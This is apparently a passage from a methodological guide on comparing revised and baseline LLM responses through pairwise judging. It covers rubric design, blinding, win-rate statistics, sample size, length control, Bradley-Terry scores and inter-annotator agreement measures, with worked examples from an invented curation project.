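The same thing can happen when a single score ranks whole systems. The translation model ALMA-13B-R ranked first on an automatic measure of overall quality, but fifth of six systems for faithfulness when Gao and colleagues had a judge model compare translations on each criterion.

Judges filling in a rubric tend to score a response higher on every criterion if they like one thing about it, which psychologists call the *halo effect*. For this reason, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) had judge models consider one criterion at a time in its main tests. Some criteria are also much harder to judge than others. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), judge models agreed with human experts 78–84% of the time on whether a response addressed its requirements, but only 50–66%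 of the time on the vaguer criterion of clear execution.

Marking items separately can also miss how they affect each other. The leap-year rule, helpful to someone writing a calendar program, is clutter to someone filling in a form. Weng and colleagues therefore add an overall score out of 10, which the judge model gives without seeing the rubric, and use code to check exact requirements such as word limits. They put the rubric score, the overall score and the code-check score on the same scale and average them. In their basic version, which weights the three equally, a response that fails its only code check can still score two-thirds of the maximum. A team that considers the 40-word limit binding should make it a condition of acceptance instead.

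For a curator, the best option is usually to record both the separate criteria and an overall verdict, because the team can then estimate which criteria drove the verdicts. Cao and colleagues did this for 21 judge models with the formula

$$\Pr(\text{A preferred}) \approx \sigma\!\left(b + \sum_k w_k d_k\right),$$

where $d_k$ records how the two responses compare on attribute $k$, $w_k$ is the weight to estimate and $b$ is a constant. The weights differed between judges but stayed much the same when the researchers estimated one judge's weights from different parts of the data.

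In a related test, the researchers fitted weights to the preference labels in three existing datasets, and prediction accuracy levelled off after about 128 to 256 labelled pairs. The invented project's 200 pairs might therefore be enough for a rough estimate of the curator's weights, especially if there are only a few criteria.

### A protocol for the comparison

The order of these steps matters, because a judge can't forget which text is the revision or what the team hoped to find.

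1. Fix the criteria before anyone reads the responses. Weng and colleagues write theirs from the prompt alone. Otherwise a judge can favour a response first and then adopt whatever standard it happens to meet. The team should also decide now which criteria are binding and roughly how to weigh the rest. Practice helps to keep the standard steady from the first pair onward: *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) gave its raters five practice questions with scored examples.

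2. Hide which text is the revision. This guards against giving credit for the label, since people tend to think better of things described as revised even without any improvement, as Garcia-Rada, John and colleagues (2019) found in *The Revision Bias*. A curator who wrote the revisions will recognise them, so somebody else should do either the writing or the judging.

3. Randomise the sides separately for each pair, and keep the key in another file. If the revision is always on the right, a habit of choosing the right-hand text will look like a preference for revisions. The effect can be large with judge models: in *MEDit-Bench* (2026), one chose a human's video edit over a model's 55.6% of the time when the human edit came first and 20.2% when it came second. Randomising doesn't correct any single verdict, but it stops the errors from all favouring the same side of the comparison.

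4. Remove formatting clues where possible. If every revision has bullet points and no baseline does, the judge will soon work out which is which. *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) strips out formatting and stylistic markers typical of particular models. The team should leave formatting alone where the revision was meant to improve it. Length is also often a giveaway, so it's worth asking the judge at the end to guess which texts were revisions. A high success rate suggests that the blinding failed, though a judge may also guess correctly just because the revisions are better.

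5. Allow ties, with separate options for two good responses and two bad ones. This prevents coin flips from entering the data as preferences. The team should decide how to count ties before it sees the results.

6. Record the strength of the preference and a one-sentence reason. Without the strength, a barely perceptible improvement counts as much as a rescued answer. Without the reason, the team can't tell which quality the judge was rewarding. People can be wrong about their own reasons, so the team should compare them with the verdicts on separate criteria.

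7. Repeat some pairs later without announcing it. This guards against relying on verdicts that the judge wouldn't give again. Zhao and colleagues repeated 30 pairs for each expert, with at least 10 others in between, and the experts gave the same answer 78.3% to 93.3% of the time. Swapping the sides in half of the repeats helps to separate a habit of favouring one side from ordinary inconsistency.

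Tiredness can undo much of this care. *Response drift across frontier large language models* limited its raters to 60 evaluations per session and told them to take breaks between sessions. At that rate, the curator in the invented project would need four sessions for the 200 pairs, plus time for the repeats. Shuffling the prompts first would keep the curator from judging mostly one kind of request when tired at the end of each session.

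## Deciding whether the revised responses won

Suppose the curator in the invented project judges all 200 pairs and prefers the revised response in 112, the baseline in 68 and neither in 20. The revisions are ahead, but a different 200 prompts would have given different counts, so the team needs to know how much of the lead could be luck.

### Wins, losses and ties

The simplest win rate leaves out the ties, so the revisions won 112 of 180 decisive pairs, or 62.2%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, suggests treating the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger set that nobody has seen. The win rate on these prompts is then an estimate of the win rate on the larger set. Its standard error, which is roughly how far such estimates tend to fall from the true value, is

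$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.622 \times 0.378}{180}} \approx 0.036.$$

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, here from about 55% to 69%. If the team repeated the exercise many times with new prompts, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true win rate.

The *sign test* checks whether a curator with no overall preference could easily have produced the same lead. Such a curator would in effect flip a coin for each decisive pair, and would choose the revision 90 times out of 180 on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{180}/2 \approx 6.7$. The actual count is 22 above 90, so

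$$z = \frac{112 - 90}{6.7} \approx 3.3.$$

Coin flips would give a lead this large, in either direction, only about once in a thousand tries.

The 20 ties can change the headline figure, depending on how the team counts them.

| Treatment of ties | Calculation | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 112 / 180 | 62.2% | 55% to 69% |
| Counted as half a win | (112 + 10) / 200 | 61.0% | 55% to 67% |
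| Counted as no win | 112 / 200 | 56.0% | 49% to 63% |

With one pair in ten tied, two equally good sets of responses would each win 45%, so 45% is the right comparison for the last interval. The result isn't doubtful just because the interval includes 50%.

With so few ties, the first two rules give nearly the same result. If the same 112 wins and 68 losses had come from 2,000 pairs with 1,820 ties, the win rate without ties would still be 62.2%, but counting ties as half would give 51.1%. It's therefore safest to report the number of wins, losses and ties.

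Half-points also require a different standard error, calculated from the spread of the actual scores. Miller points out that Meta's Llama 3 report used the formula for right-or-wrong scores even when scores were fractional, which tends to make the confidence intervals too wide.

### When each response is right or wrong

Some prompts have answers that anyone can check, such as a sum or a program with tests. Each pair then has one of four outcomes: both responses are right, both are wrong, only the revision is right, or only the baseline is right. *McNemar's test* uses only the last two outcomes, because the others don't favour either response. If $b$ is the number of pairs in which only the revision is right and $c$ the number in which only the baseline is right, then

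$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}}.$$

With 112 for $b$ and 68 for $c$, this is the sign test again.

Ning and colleagues used McNemar's test, with a small correction for whole-number counts, to compare revising a real draft with reviewing an empty one. On the 198 GPQA questions, GPT-5-mini got 157 right with Gemini Flash Lite's real drafts and 148 with empty ones. It got 16 questions right only with the real draft and 7 only with the empty one. A split at least that uneven would occur about 9.5% of the time if the drafts made no difference, so the 4.5-point gain is weak evidence that they helped.

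On the 1,054 programming problems, the same model scored 3.1 points lower with real drafts than with empty ones. This difference is smaller, but the evidence for it is much stronger. The two conditions gave different results on 119 problems, and the model did better with the empty draft on 76 of them. A split this uneven would occur by chance only about 0.3% of the time.

Matching the answers question by question also makes the estimate more precise. If the two GPQA scores had come from separate sets of 198 questions, the margin of error on the 4.5-point gain would be about 8.3 points. The margin is about 4.7 points because both conditions used the same questions, and the model got most of them right in both or wrong in both. Miller calls this a "free" reduction in variance and recommends it whenever two models have answered the same questions.

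### How many pairs are enough

Before judging starts, the team can work out how many pairs it needs. *Power* is the chance that a test will detect a difference that really exists, and researchers often aim for 80%. For a true win rate $p$, a sign test at the 5% level needs about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

decisive pairs. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. If the true win rate is 60%, the team needs about 190 decisive pairs. If it's 55%, the team needs about 780, because halving the lead roughly quadruples the number. With one pair in ten tied, 780 decisive pairs means about 870 prompts.

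With 180 decisive pairs, the invented project has a 77% chance of detecting a true win rate of 60% but only a 27% chance of detecting one of 55%. Scheurer and colleagues compared two trained models on 100 new posts and observed a win rate of 57%. If that was the true rate, a test of that size would have only about a 30% chance of detecting it.

When a small project finds a significant win, the measured win rate will tend to be too high. With 180 decisive pairs, the revisions need at least 104 wins, or 57.8%, to pass the sign test. If their true win rate is 55%, every result that passes will overstate it by about 2.8 points or more.

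The team also has to fix the number of pairs in advance and keep to it. Testing after every 20 pairs and stopping as soon as the revisions or the baselines are significantly ahead raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to nearly 20% over ten checks.

### Several verdicts on one prompt

These calculations assume that the verdicts are independent. Suppose the team had instead written five revisions for each of 36 prompts, giving the same 180 decisive verdicts. If the baseline for one prompt is terrible, all five revisions will probably beat it, and the fifth win will add little to what the team learned from the first.

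The *design effect* measures how much this matters:

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the number of verdicts per prompt and $\rho$ is the correlation between verdicts on the same prompt. A correlation of 0 means the verdicts are independent, and 1 means they are always the same. With five verdicts per prompt and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 3, so the 180 verdicts are worth only 60 independent ones. The interval around 62.2% widens to between about 50% and 74%, and $z$ falls from 3.3 to 1.9. The win is no longer significant at the 5% level.

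Correlations this large occur in real tests. Miller compared standard errors that allowed for related questions with simple ones that didn't. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the correct standard error was about three times the simple one. On MGSM, which has 250 maths questions, each in ten languages, it was 1.88 times as large, which implies a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of the same question. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10% larger.

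The team can also allow for this without estimating a correlation. It draws prompts at random from its set, with repeats allowed, keeps all the verdicts on each prompt together, and recalculates the win rate. It repeats this a few thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the win rates as its interval. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this method for models' answers to paraphrased questions, resampling whole questions instead of individual paraphrases. It also cites a 2026 finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

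### More prompts or more judges

A fixed number of verdicts gives the most precise result when spread over as many prompts as possible, because the design effect is smallest when each prompt gets one verdict. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) likewise found in practice that rankings of translation systems were more stable when each document got one rating than when half as many documents got two each.

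Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) reached a more mixed result in *Forest vs Tree*. They fitted simulated ratings to five sets of human labels, then compared a simulated model that matched the human ratings with one that had added noise. They varied the total number of ratings and the number per item to find the smallest total needed to tell the models apart reliably.

The best number of ratings per item depended on the measure. One or two usually worked best for accuracy against the most common human answer, and more than ten usually worked best for measures that compare the whole spread of human answers. On a set of comments that people had rated for toxicity, accuracy needed 2,500 ratings in total, with one per comment, while a measure of the whole spread needed 1,000, with 120 per comment. Those 1,000 ratings cover only about eight comments, which may be enough in a simulation but would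 be a poor sample of what people write online. Pandita and colleagues say they haven't checked their results by collecting new ratings.

A win rate is closer to the first kind of measure, so the invented project should generally prefer more prompts. But a new prompt also needs a new revision, which takes longer to write than a verdict does to give. If preparing a prompt and its revision costs $c_p$ and each verdict costs $c_v$, the most precise win rate for a given total cost comes from about

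$$m = \sqrt{\frac{c_p}{c_v} \cdot \frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

verdicts per prompt, each from a different judge. If preparation takes eight minutes, a verdict takes two and the correlation is 0.5, the best number is two. If the correlation is only 0.2, it is four.

The team could also generate more than one response per prompt. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, notes that two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. In Miller's example with 198 questions, the smallest difference between two models that a comparison could reliably detect falls from 13.2 points with one answer per question to 7.5 points with ten. Those figures depend on his assumptions about how much answers vary, but they suggest that extra responses can help a lot when new prompts are scarce.

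### Comparing more than two versions

A win rate is enough while the team compares one set of revisions with one set of baselines. The Bradley–Terry model, which reward models use to link scores to verdicts, would add no information. It would score the revisions $\ln(112/68) \approx 0.50$ higher than the baselines, which is the 62.2% win rate on a different scale.

The model becomes useful when the team tries several kinds of revision but doesn't compare every pair. It then gives each version a single score, as a reward model does for each response.

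Suppose version A is the original set of revisions, version B beats A 60% of the time, and version C beats the baseline 65% of the time. C has the higher win rate, but B faced a stronger opponent. B's score is about 0.41 above A's, and A's is about 0.49 above the baseline's. B is therefore about 0.90 above the baseline, and the Bradley-Terry model predicts that it would beat the baseline about 71% of the time. The standard model doesn't allow for ties, so the team would have to leave them out, count them as half a win for each side, or use an extended version.

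The prediction for B assumes that one number can describe how good each version is. Lambert warns in his lecture on preference data that preferences about complex things can be circular. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time over equal numbers of comparisons, the model gives all three the same score and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair. Before relying on an important prediction, the team should run some of the predicted comparisons directly.

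### Taking out the effect of length

If the winning revisions are mostly longer than their baselines, the team may want to know how they would have done at equal length. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to estimate this. AlpacaEval uses a judge model to compare responses to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. The baseline model's win rate against its own ordinary responses was 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

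Their method fits a formula that predicts each verdict from the length difference and other factors. A simple version for the invented project would be

$$\Pr(\text{revision preferred}) = \sigma\!\left(a + \phi \tanh\frac{d}{s}\right),$$

where $d$ is the revision's length minus the baseline's, $s$ is the standard deviation of those differences, and $\tanh$ is a function that levels off, so that very large differences count for little more than large ones. The team estimates $a$ and $\phi$ from the verdicts, then sets $d$ to zero. What remains, $\sigma(a)$, is the length-controlled win rate. If $a$ is 0.2 and $\phi$ is 0.4, revisions that are one standard deviation longer than their baselines win about 62% of the time, but revisions of equal length win only 55%.

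Dubois and colleagues' full formula also has a term for the difficulty of each instruction. With the length term set to zero, the concise and detailed versions of the baseline model scored 41.9% and 51.6%, much closer than before. The adjustment also raised the correlation between the model rankings and human rankings on a public comparison site from 0.94 to 0.98.

Sometimes the team should give credit for length. In HelpSteer3, for example, code grew longer partly because editors handled more cases. A length-controlled win rate would take away some of the credit for that work, because the formula can't separate useful additions from padding.

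It also assumes that some revisions are longer than their baselines and others shorter. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues point out that AlpacaEval doesn't check this. If every revision is much longer than its baseline, the win rate at equal length is a guess about pairs that nobody has judged. They suggest prompting models for shorter or longer answers, and the team could likewise ask its reviser for some short revisions.

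People can exploit the length adjustment too. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's responses to a few characters, except for those that were much better than the baseline's and about the same length. The adjustment treated the losses as an effect of shortness and raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Restricting the length term lowered it to 12.2%, still more than three times the unadjusted figure. There is little reason to worry about deliberate cheating in the invented project, but the same error could occur by accident if the reviser tends to write short answers to prompts it doesn't understand.

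### The best of many attempts

The 62.2% win rate would be weaker evidence if the team had tried ten ways of revising and reported only the best. Suppose all ten are only as good as the baseline, so each has a true win rate of 50%. With 180 decisive verdicts each, the standard error is about 3.7 points. If the results are independent, the best of the ten will score about 55.7% on average, and there is a 22% chance that at least one will pass the sign test as a significant improvement. Using the same baselines for all ten makes their results partly correlated, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

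The highest-scoring version may still be the right one to choose, but its score is too high because it was partly lucky, just as the worst-scoring baselines are partly unlucky. Deciding how to count ties after seeing the results inflates the score in the same way, as does dropping a group of prompts on which the revisions did badly.

Testing the winner on new prompts corrects this. The team picks a winner on the first 200 prompts and stops changing it, then has the curator compare the winner's revisions with baselines on prompts that weren't used to pick it. Luck on the old prompts can't inflate the new win rate. In the example with ten useless versions, the new rate would average 50%. The team has to report the new result alone, because pooling it with the old one would bring back part of the inflation. If the winner fails and the team uses the new prompts to pick another version, it will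 need a third set to test that one.

### New prompts, same curator

The interval from 55% to 69% describes how the win rate might change with other prompts of the same kind, judged by the same curator. It doesn't account for how a different curator might judge the responses.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, studied the effect of ignoring that the same people rate many items. They used real ratings to simulate comparisons between two models. In one set of ratings, the same people had rated all 20 comments in a batch. Keeping those batches and their raters together in the simulation raised the number of ratings needed for a significant result from 500 to 2,500 on four of the eight measures, including accuracy. A team with one curator can't make this correction from its own data, because all the ratings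 come from the same person.

A hypothetical figure shows how much the choice of curator could matter. Suppose that each judge has a personal long-run win rate for these revisions, and that those rates vary between people with a standard deviation of 7 points. The uncertainty from the choice of curator combines with the 3.6 points from the choice of prompts to give

$$\sqrt{3.6^2 + 7^2} \approx 7.9 \text{ points},$$

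and the interval for judges in general runs from about 47% to 78%. It includes 50%, so the team could no longer be confident that people on average prefer the revisions. Adding prompts would reduce the 3.6 but leave the 7 unchanged, and the team can't find out whether 7 is realistic without asking other people to judge the same pairs.

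## Agreement between different judges

The curator's 62.2% win rate might reflect one person's taste, so the team in the invented project asks a second person to judge the 180 decisive pairs. The second judge hasn't seen the curator's verdicts and has to pick a winner every time.

| | Second judge prefers revision | Second judge prefers baseline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curator prefers revision | 80 | 32 | 112 |
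| Curator prefers baseline | 28 | 40 | 68 |
| Total | 108 | 72 | 180 |

The curator judged the revision better in 62% of the pairs, and the second judge did in 60%. This 2-point gap is much smaller than the hypothetical 7-point spread between judges, but two people are too few to measure a spread.

The curator and the second judge agree much less about which revisions are better. The second judge confirms 80 of the curator's 112 picks, or 71%. That figure overstates their agreement, because the second judge prefers the revision in 60% of all pairs and would have confirmed about 67 of 112 pairs chosen at random. Fine-tuning on the curator's picks would train the model on 32 responses that the second judge considers worse than the model's originals.

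In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of models on professional work in fields such as law, nursing and finance, experts compared a model's work with a human professional's. When other experts reviewed a sample of the tasks that GPT-5 had lost, about 23% of their ratings put GPT-5's work ahead.

### Agreement beyond chance

The two judges agree on 120 of the 180 pairs, or 66.7%. But they would agree on many pairs even if their choices had nothing to do with each other. Given how often each one picks the revision, the expected agreement is

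$$0.622 \times 0.600 + 0.378 \times 0.400 \approx 0.524.$$

*Cohen's kappa* measures how far two judges get from chance agreement towards perfect agreement. If $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ the expected agreement, then

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e} = \frac{0.667 - 0.524}{1 - 0.524} \approx 0.30.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means as much agreement as chance would produce, and a negative value means less agreement than chance would produce. With 180 pairs, the 95% interval for kappa runs from about 0.15 to 0.44.

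Cohen's kappa suits two judges who put the same items into unordered categories. If they use a graded scale, from "baseline much better" to "revision much better", it treats a one-step difference as harshly as opposite verdicts. *Weighted kappa* corrects this:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, o_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, e_{ij}}.$$

Here $o_{ij}$ is the share of items that one judge grades $i$ and the other grades $j$, and $e_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance. With these quadratic weights, a four-step disagreement counts 16 times as much as a one-step one. In *BLUEPRINT Rebuilding a Legacy* (2026), two raters graded the relevance of search results from 0 to 2 and agreed 72.8% of the time. Their unweighted kappa was 0.36 and their quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.52.

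*Fleiss' kappa* is for three or more judges. Every item must get the same number of verdicts, but the judges can differ from item to item. $P_o$ becomes the average share of judge pairs that agree on an item, so a 2–1 split counts as one agreeing pair out of three. $P_e$ comes from the pooled verdicts of all the judges.

*Krippendorff's alpha* also works when some verdicts are missing, and it has versions for categories, ordered grades and numbers. It compares the observed disagreement $D_o$ with the disagreement $D_e$ expected if the same verdicts were shuffled at random:

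$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

*DeepSurvey* (2026) notes that alpha and Fleiss' kappa are nearly equal for unordered labels when no verdicts are missing. For the invented project, Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa and alpha all round to 0.30.

### High agreement with a kappa of zero

*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests whether models know when to apply a user's stated preference. Two annotators checked whether 200 pairs of test situations were properly matched. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, so they agreed 99.5% of the time, but kappa was 0.000. Kappa was zero because one annotator accepted every pair, which made the agreement expected by chance 99.5% as well.

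On another question, one annotator rejected three of 400 items and the other rejected six, with none in common. They agreed on 97.75% of the items, but kappa was −0.010. On a third question, both accepted all 400, which leaves kappa undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

A zero like this makes sense if the annotators' job is to find the faulty items, because they have shown no ability to find the same ones. As Lu and colleagues point out, agreement on the common answer doesn't establish agreement on the exceptions. The 99.5% is more informative if the aim is to show that nearly all the items are sound.

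Some researchers switch to Gwet's AC1, which has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. With two possible answers, the estimate is $2q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the share of one answer averaged across the judges, so it is low when nearly all the answers are the same. The 200 matched pairs would get an AC1 of about 0.995. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), annotators answered "yes" on completeness 11.8% of the time, and the same answers produced a kappa of 0.411 and an AC1 of 0.846. Because the two measures can differ this much, a team should choose one before it sees the results.

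Kappa can also fall because the reviser is good. If both judges preferred the revision in 95% of pairs, they would agree 90.5% of the time by chance, so an actual agreement of 92% would give a kappa of only 0.16. The same thing happens on graded scales when the items are similar. In *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (2026), experts rated the same six counselling sessions, and 94% of their paired ratings were within one point of each other, but alpha was 0.24 because the ratings varied so little.

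Researchers often interpret kappa using bands that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977: "fair" from 0.21 to 0.40, "moderate" from 0.41 to 0.60 and "substantial" from 0.61 to 0.80. These cutoffs are conventions. Weighting alone moved the relevance ratings in *BLUEPRINT* from "fair" to "moderate". In *DIYHealth Suite* (2026), five clinical raters ranked six answers and most kappas reached "substantial", but the researchers counted ranks one place apart as agreement. Two random ranks would agree by that definition 44% of the time. Kappa corrects for this chance agreement, but a stricter definition could still have given a different value.

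How much agreement is enough also depends on how the team will use the verdicts. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* reports an alpha of 0.571 for a single annotator's grade, below the level Krippendorff considers reliable, but a reliability of 0.802 for the panel's average grade. Likewise, a kappa of 0.30 may be enough to show that the revisions win overall, because random errors partly cancel over 180 pairs, but it's a weak basis for deciding whether a single revision belongs in the training set.

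### From agreement to accuracy

It's tempting to infer from agreement that the judges are right. Suppose one response in each pair really is better, and each judge identifies it with probability $p$, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement is

$$A = p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

Solving for $p$, and assuming the judges do better than coin flips, gives

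$$p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2}.$$

Agreement of 68% implies that each judge is right 80% of the time, since both are then right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time ($0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68$). The 66.7% agreement in the invented project implies that each judge is right about 79% of the time.

This inference fails if the judges make the same mistakes. Suppose that one response is noticeably longer in 36% of pairs and both judges pick it, while they both guess in the other 64%. They agree on all of the first group and half of the second, which again makes 68%. If the longer response is better only half the time, each judge is right 50% of the time. The agreement rate alone doesn't distinguish these judges from the pair who are right 80% of the time.

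Disagreement is more informative than agreement. The curator and the second judge disagree on 60 pairs. If each of those pairs has a right answer, one judge must be wrong about each, so at least 60 of their 360 verdicts are wrong and their average accuracy is at most 83%. This limit holds whether or not their errors are independent.

### How often judges agree in practice

People agree most when they check specific facts. In *MKA* (2026), experts marked professional tasks against rubric items such as computed values and required fields, and gave the same pass or fail 99.8% of the time. In *GDPval*, experts chose the better of two complete pieces of work and agreed 70.8% of the time. In *LegalRewardBench* (2026), annotators used a rubric to judge legal preference pairs, and agreement was around 80% in a double-blind check of 5% of the pairs.

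In the largest recent dataset covered here, from *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. Agreement was lower in *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence for which three people judged conversations. Two judges agreed on the better conversation 57.6% of the time on average, and one pair of judges agreed only 49.1% of the time.

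Medical expertise doesn't guarantee agreement. Physicians comparing responses in *MedSonor* (2026) agreed 59.6% of the time, and the two senior physicians agreed least, at 52.9%. They had only 18 comparisons in common, so the 95% interval for the overall figure runs from 46% to 74%. In *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), three physicians compared simulated patients, and their Fleiss' kappa was −0.06. A gastroenterologist marked 22 of the 41 cases "comparable", mostly ones outside that specialty. The other verdicts heavily favoured one simulator, so kappa was low for the same reason as in *PairPref*.

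Older figures come from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which obtained each annotator's verdicts for two datasets from around 2024. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five.

| Source | What people judged | Agreement | Chance-corrected | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MKA*, 2026 | Professional work, item by item | 99.8% | Fleiss' kappa 0.996 | None, pass or fail only |
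| *LegalRewardBench*, 2026 | Legal responses | About 80% | – | Not given with the figure |
| *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, 2026 | Winner of a two-way contest | 72.1% | Fleiss' kappa 0.421 | None, two options |
| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics*, 2026 | Research reports | 71.4% | Fleiss' kappa 0.428 | Not given with the figure |
| *MedSonor*, 2026 | Medical responses | 59.6% | – | A separate category |
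| *AttuneBench*, 2026 | Emotional conversations | 57.6% | Cohen's kappa −0.02 to 0.23 | None, two options |
| *Think Like a Doctor*, 2026 | Simulated patients | – | Fleiss' kappa −0.06 | "Comparable" is a third option |
| *GDPval*, 2025 | Professional work, overall | 70.8% | – | A tie against a win counts as half agreement |
| History: HelpSteer2 | Chat responses | – | Weighted kappa 0.389 | Equal scores are a tie |
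| History: MultiPref | Chat responses | – | Weighted kappa 0.268 | The middle of a graded scale |

Differences in how ties are scored can account for much of the gap between two rows. Judges who chose at random, picking each response 40% of the time and a tie 20% of the time, would agree 36% of the time under the rule in *MedSonor*, where only identical answers match, and 52% of the time under the half-credit rule in *GDPval*. If the real judges used ties that often, *MedSonor*'s 59.6% and *GDPval*'s 70.8% would correspond to nearly equal chance-corrected values of 0.37 and 0.39. *GDPval* calls the standard coefficients less applicable because its scores are ordered, but weighted kappa and the ordinal version of alpha are designed for ordered scores.

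Discarding ties also affects agreement figures. *ResponseRank* (2025) found that 26% of the MultiPref annotations it used were ties, and ignored them in both training and testing. In the invented project, the second judge similarly saw only the pairs on which the curator had a preference. The two would probably have agreed less often on the 20 pairs the curator called ties, so the 66.7% may overstate their agreement.

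### Why judges disagree

Zhang and colleagues classed a pair of responses as having "diverging preferences" if its annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. This applied to 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. The 39% is not the rate at which two people disagree, because a larger group is more likely to include a dissenter. If four independent judges were each right 79% of the time, any two of them would disagree on a third of the pairs, but at least one of the four would dissent on 61%. Zhang and colleagues also found that in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had an annotator who strongly preferred it.

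They then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
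| Refusal for lack of capability | 4% | 4% |
| Answering or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste rather than annotators' mistakes. *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites the same work as showing that fewer than a quarter of the disagreements are pure annotation error.

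The evidence for that is weaker than it sounds. The last category counts errors in the responses, which some annotators notice and others miss, not errors by the annotators. The researchers also inferred the causes from the texts, so if an annotator clicked the wrong button on two responses of very different length, the disagreement could easily be classified under "length". The sorting also took judgment. When three of the researchers labelled the same 50 pairs from each dataset, their agreement (kappa) was 0.59 and 0.58.

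Some disagreement certainly comes from mistakes. A judge of the deposit email may not count the words and so miss that the baseline is over the limit. People are also inconsistent, as the repeated comparisons in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* showed, so two people can disagree without any lasting difference in their preferences.

Unclear tasks also cause judges to disagree. One HelpSteer2 user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). One response introduced itself as a server, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Both are reasonable readings of the request, and more careful judges wouldn't settle which one the user meant, though rewriting the request might.

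Judges can also understand a task the same way but apply a criterion differently. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 emotional-support responses on three qualities. Their weighted kappa was 0.80 for "Soothe", 0.69 for "Reframe" and 0.40 for "Endorse". The intervals are wide, but the two experts apparently agreed much more on some criteria than on others. With a detailed rubric, judges can agree well even on sensitive subjects. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians judging how chatbots handled suicide risk reached a reliability of 0.77. Agreement also varies by subject. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics*, it was 0.503 for law and regulation but 0.348 for the arts.

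A clearer rubric won't remove disagreements over taste and values unless it specifies which preference to follow. For example, one judge may want a firm email to the landlord and another a polite one, even when they describe the two emails the same way.

Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hidden Consensus* that choosing a single winner can make people look more divided than they are. Twenty Malaysians took part, and three of them judged each prompt, marking each of its three responses as acceptable or not. On 79% of 107 prompts, a majority accepted at least two responses, so choosing one winner would discard another response that most of the judges accepted. One example is the date of Malaysia's independence. Malaya became independent in 1957 and joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia in 1963, so either date can be a reasonable answer.

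The 79% is weak evidence for their view, though. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses, or 65%. If they had approved responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority winners. Participants' written reasons are better evidence, because some explain why a discarded response makes sense from a local or cultural point of view. The method is also useful for a curator, since two judges who pick different emails may each consider both good enough to send.

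A verdict can also reflect no preference at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators often give answers when they have no settled view. Researchers must then distinguish people who want different things from people who had no preference until someone asked. The paper seems right that a team should find out whether the verdicts measure anything before deciding how to combine them.

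### Removing disagreement by voting

Researchers who treat disagreement as noise usually try to average it out. If independent judges are each right 80% of the time, a majority vote of three is right about 90% of the time, and a majority vote of five about 94%.

Majority voting doesn't correct a bias that the judges share. If every judge favours long responses, a larger panel will choose long responses more reliably. Voting also hides minority preferences. Suppose 60% of users prefer a firm email and 40% prefer a polite one. A panel of three drawn at random from these users would choose the firm email 65% of the time, and a panel of 25 would choose it about 85% of the time, although the split among users is the same.

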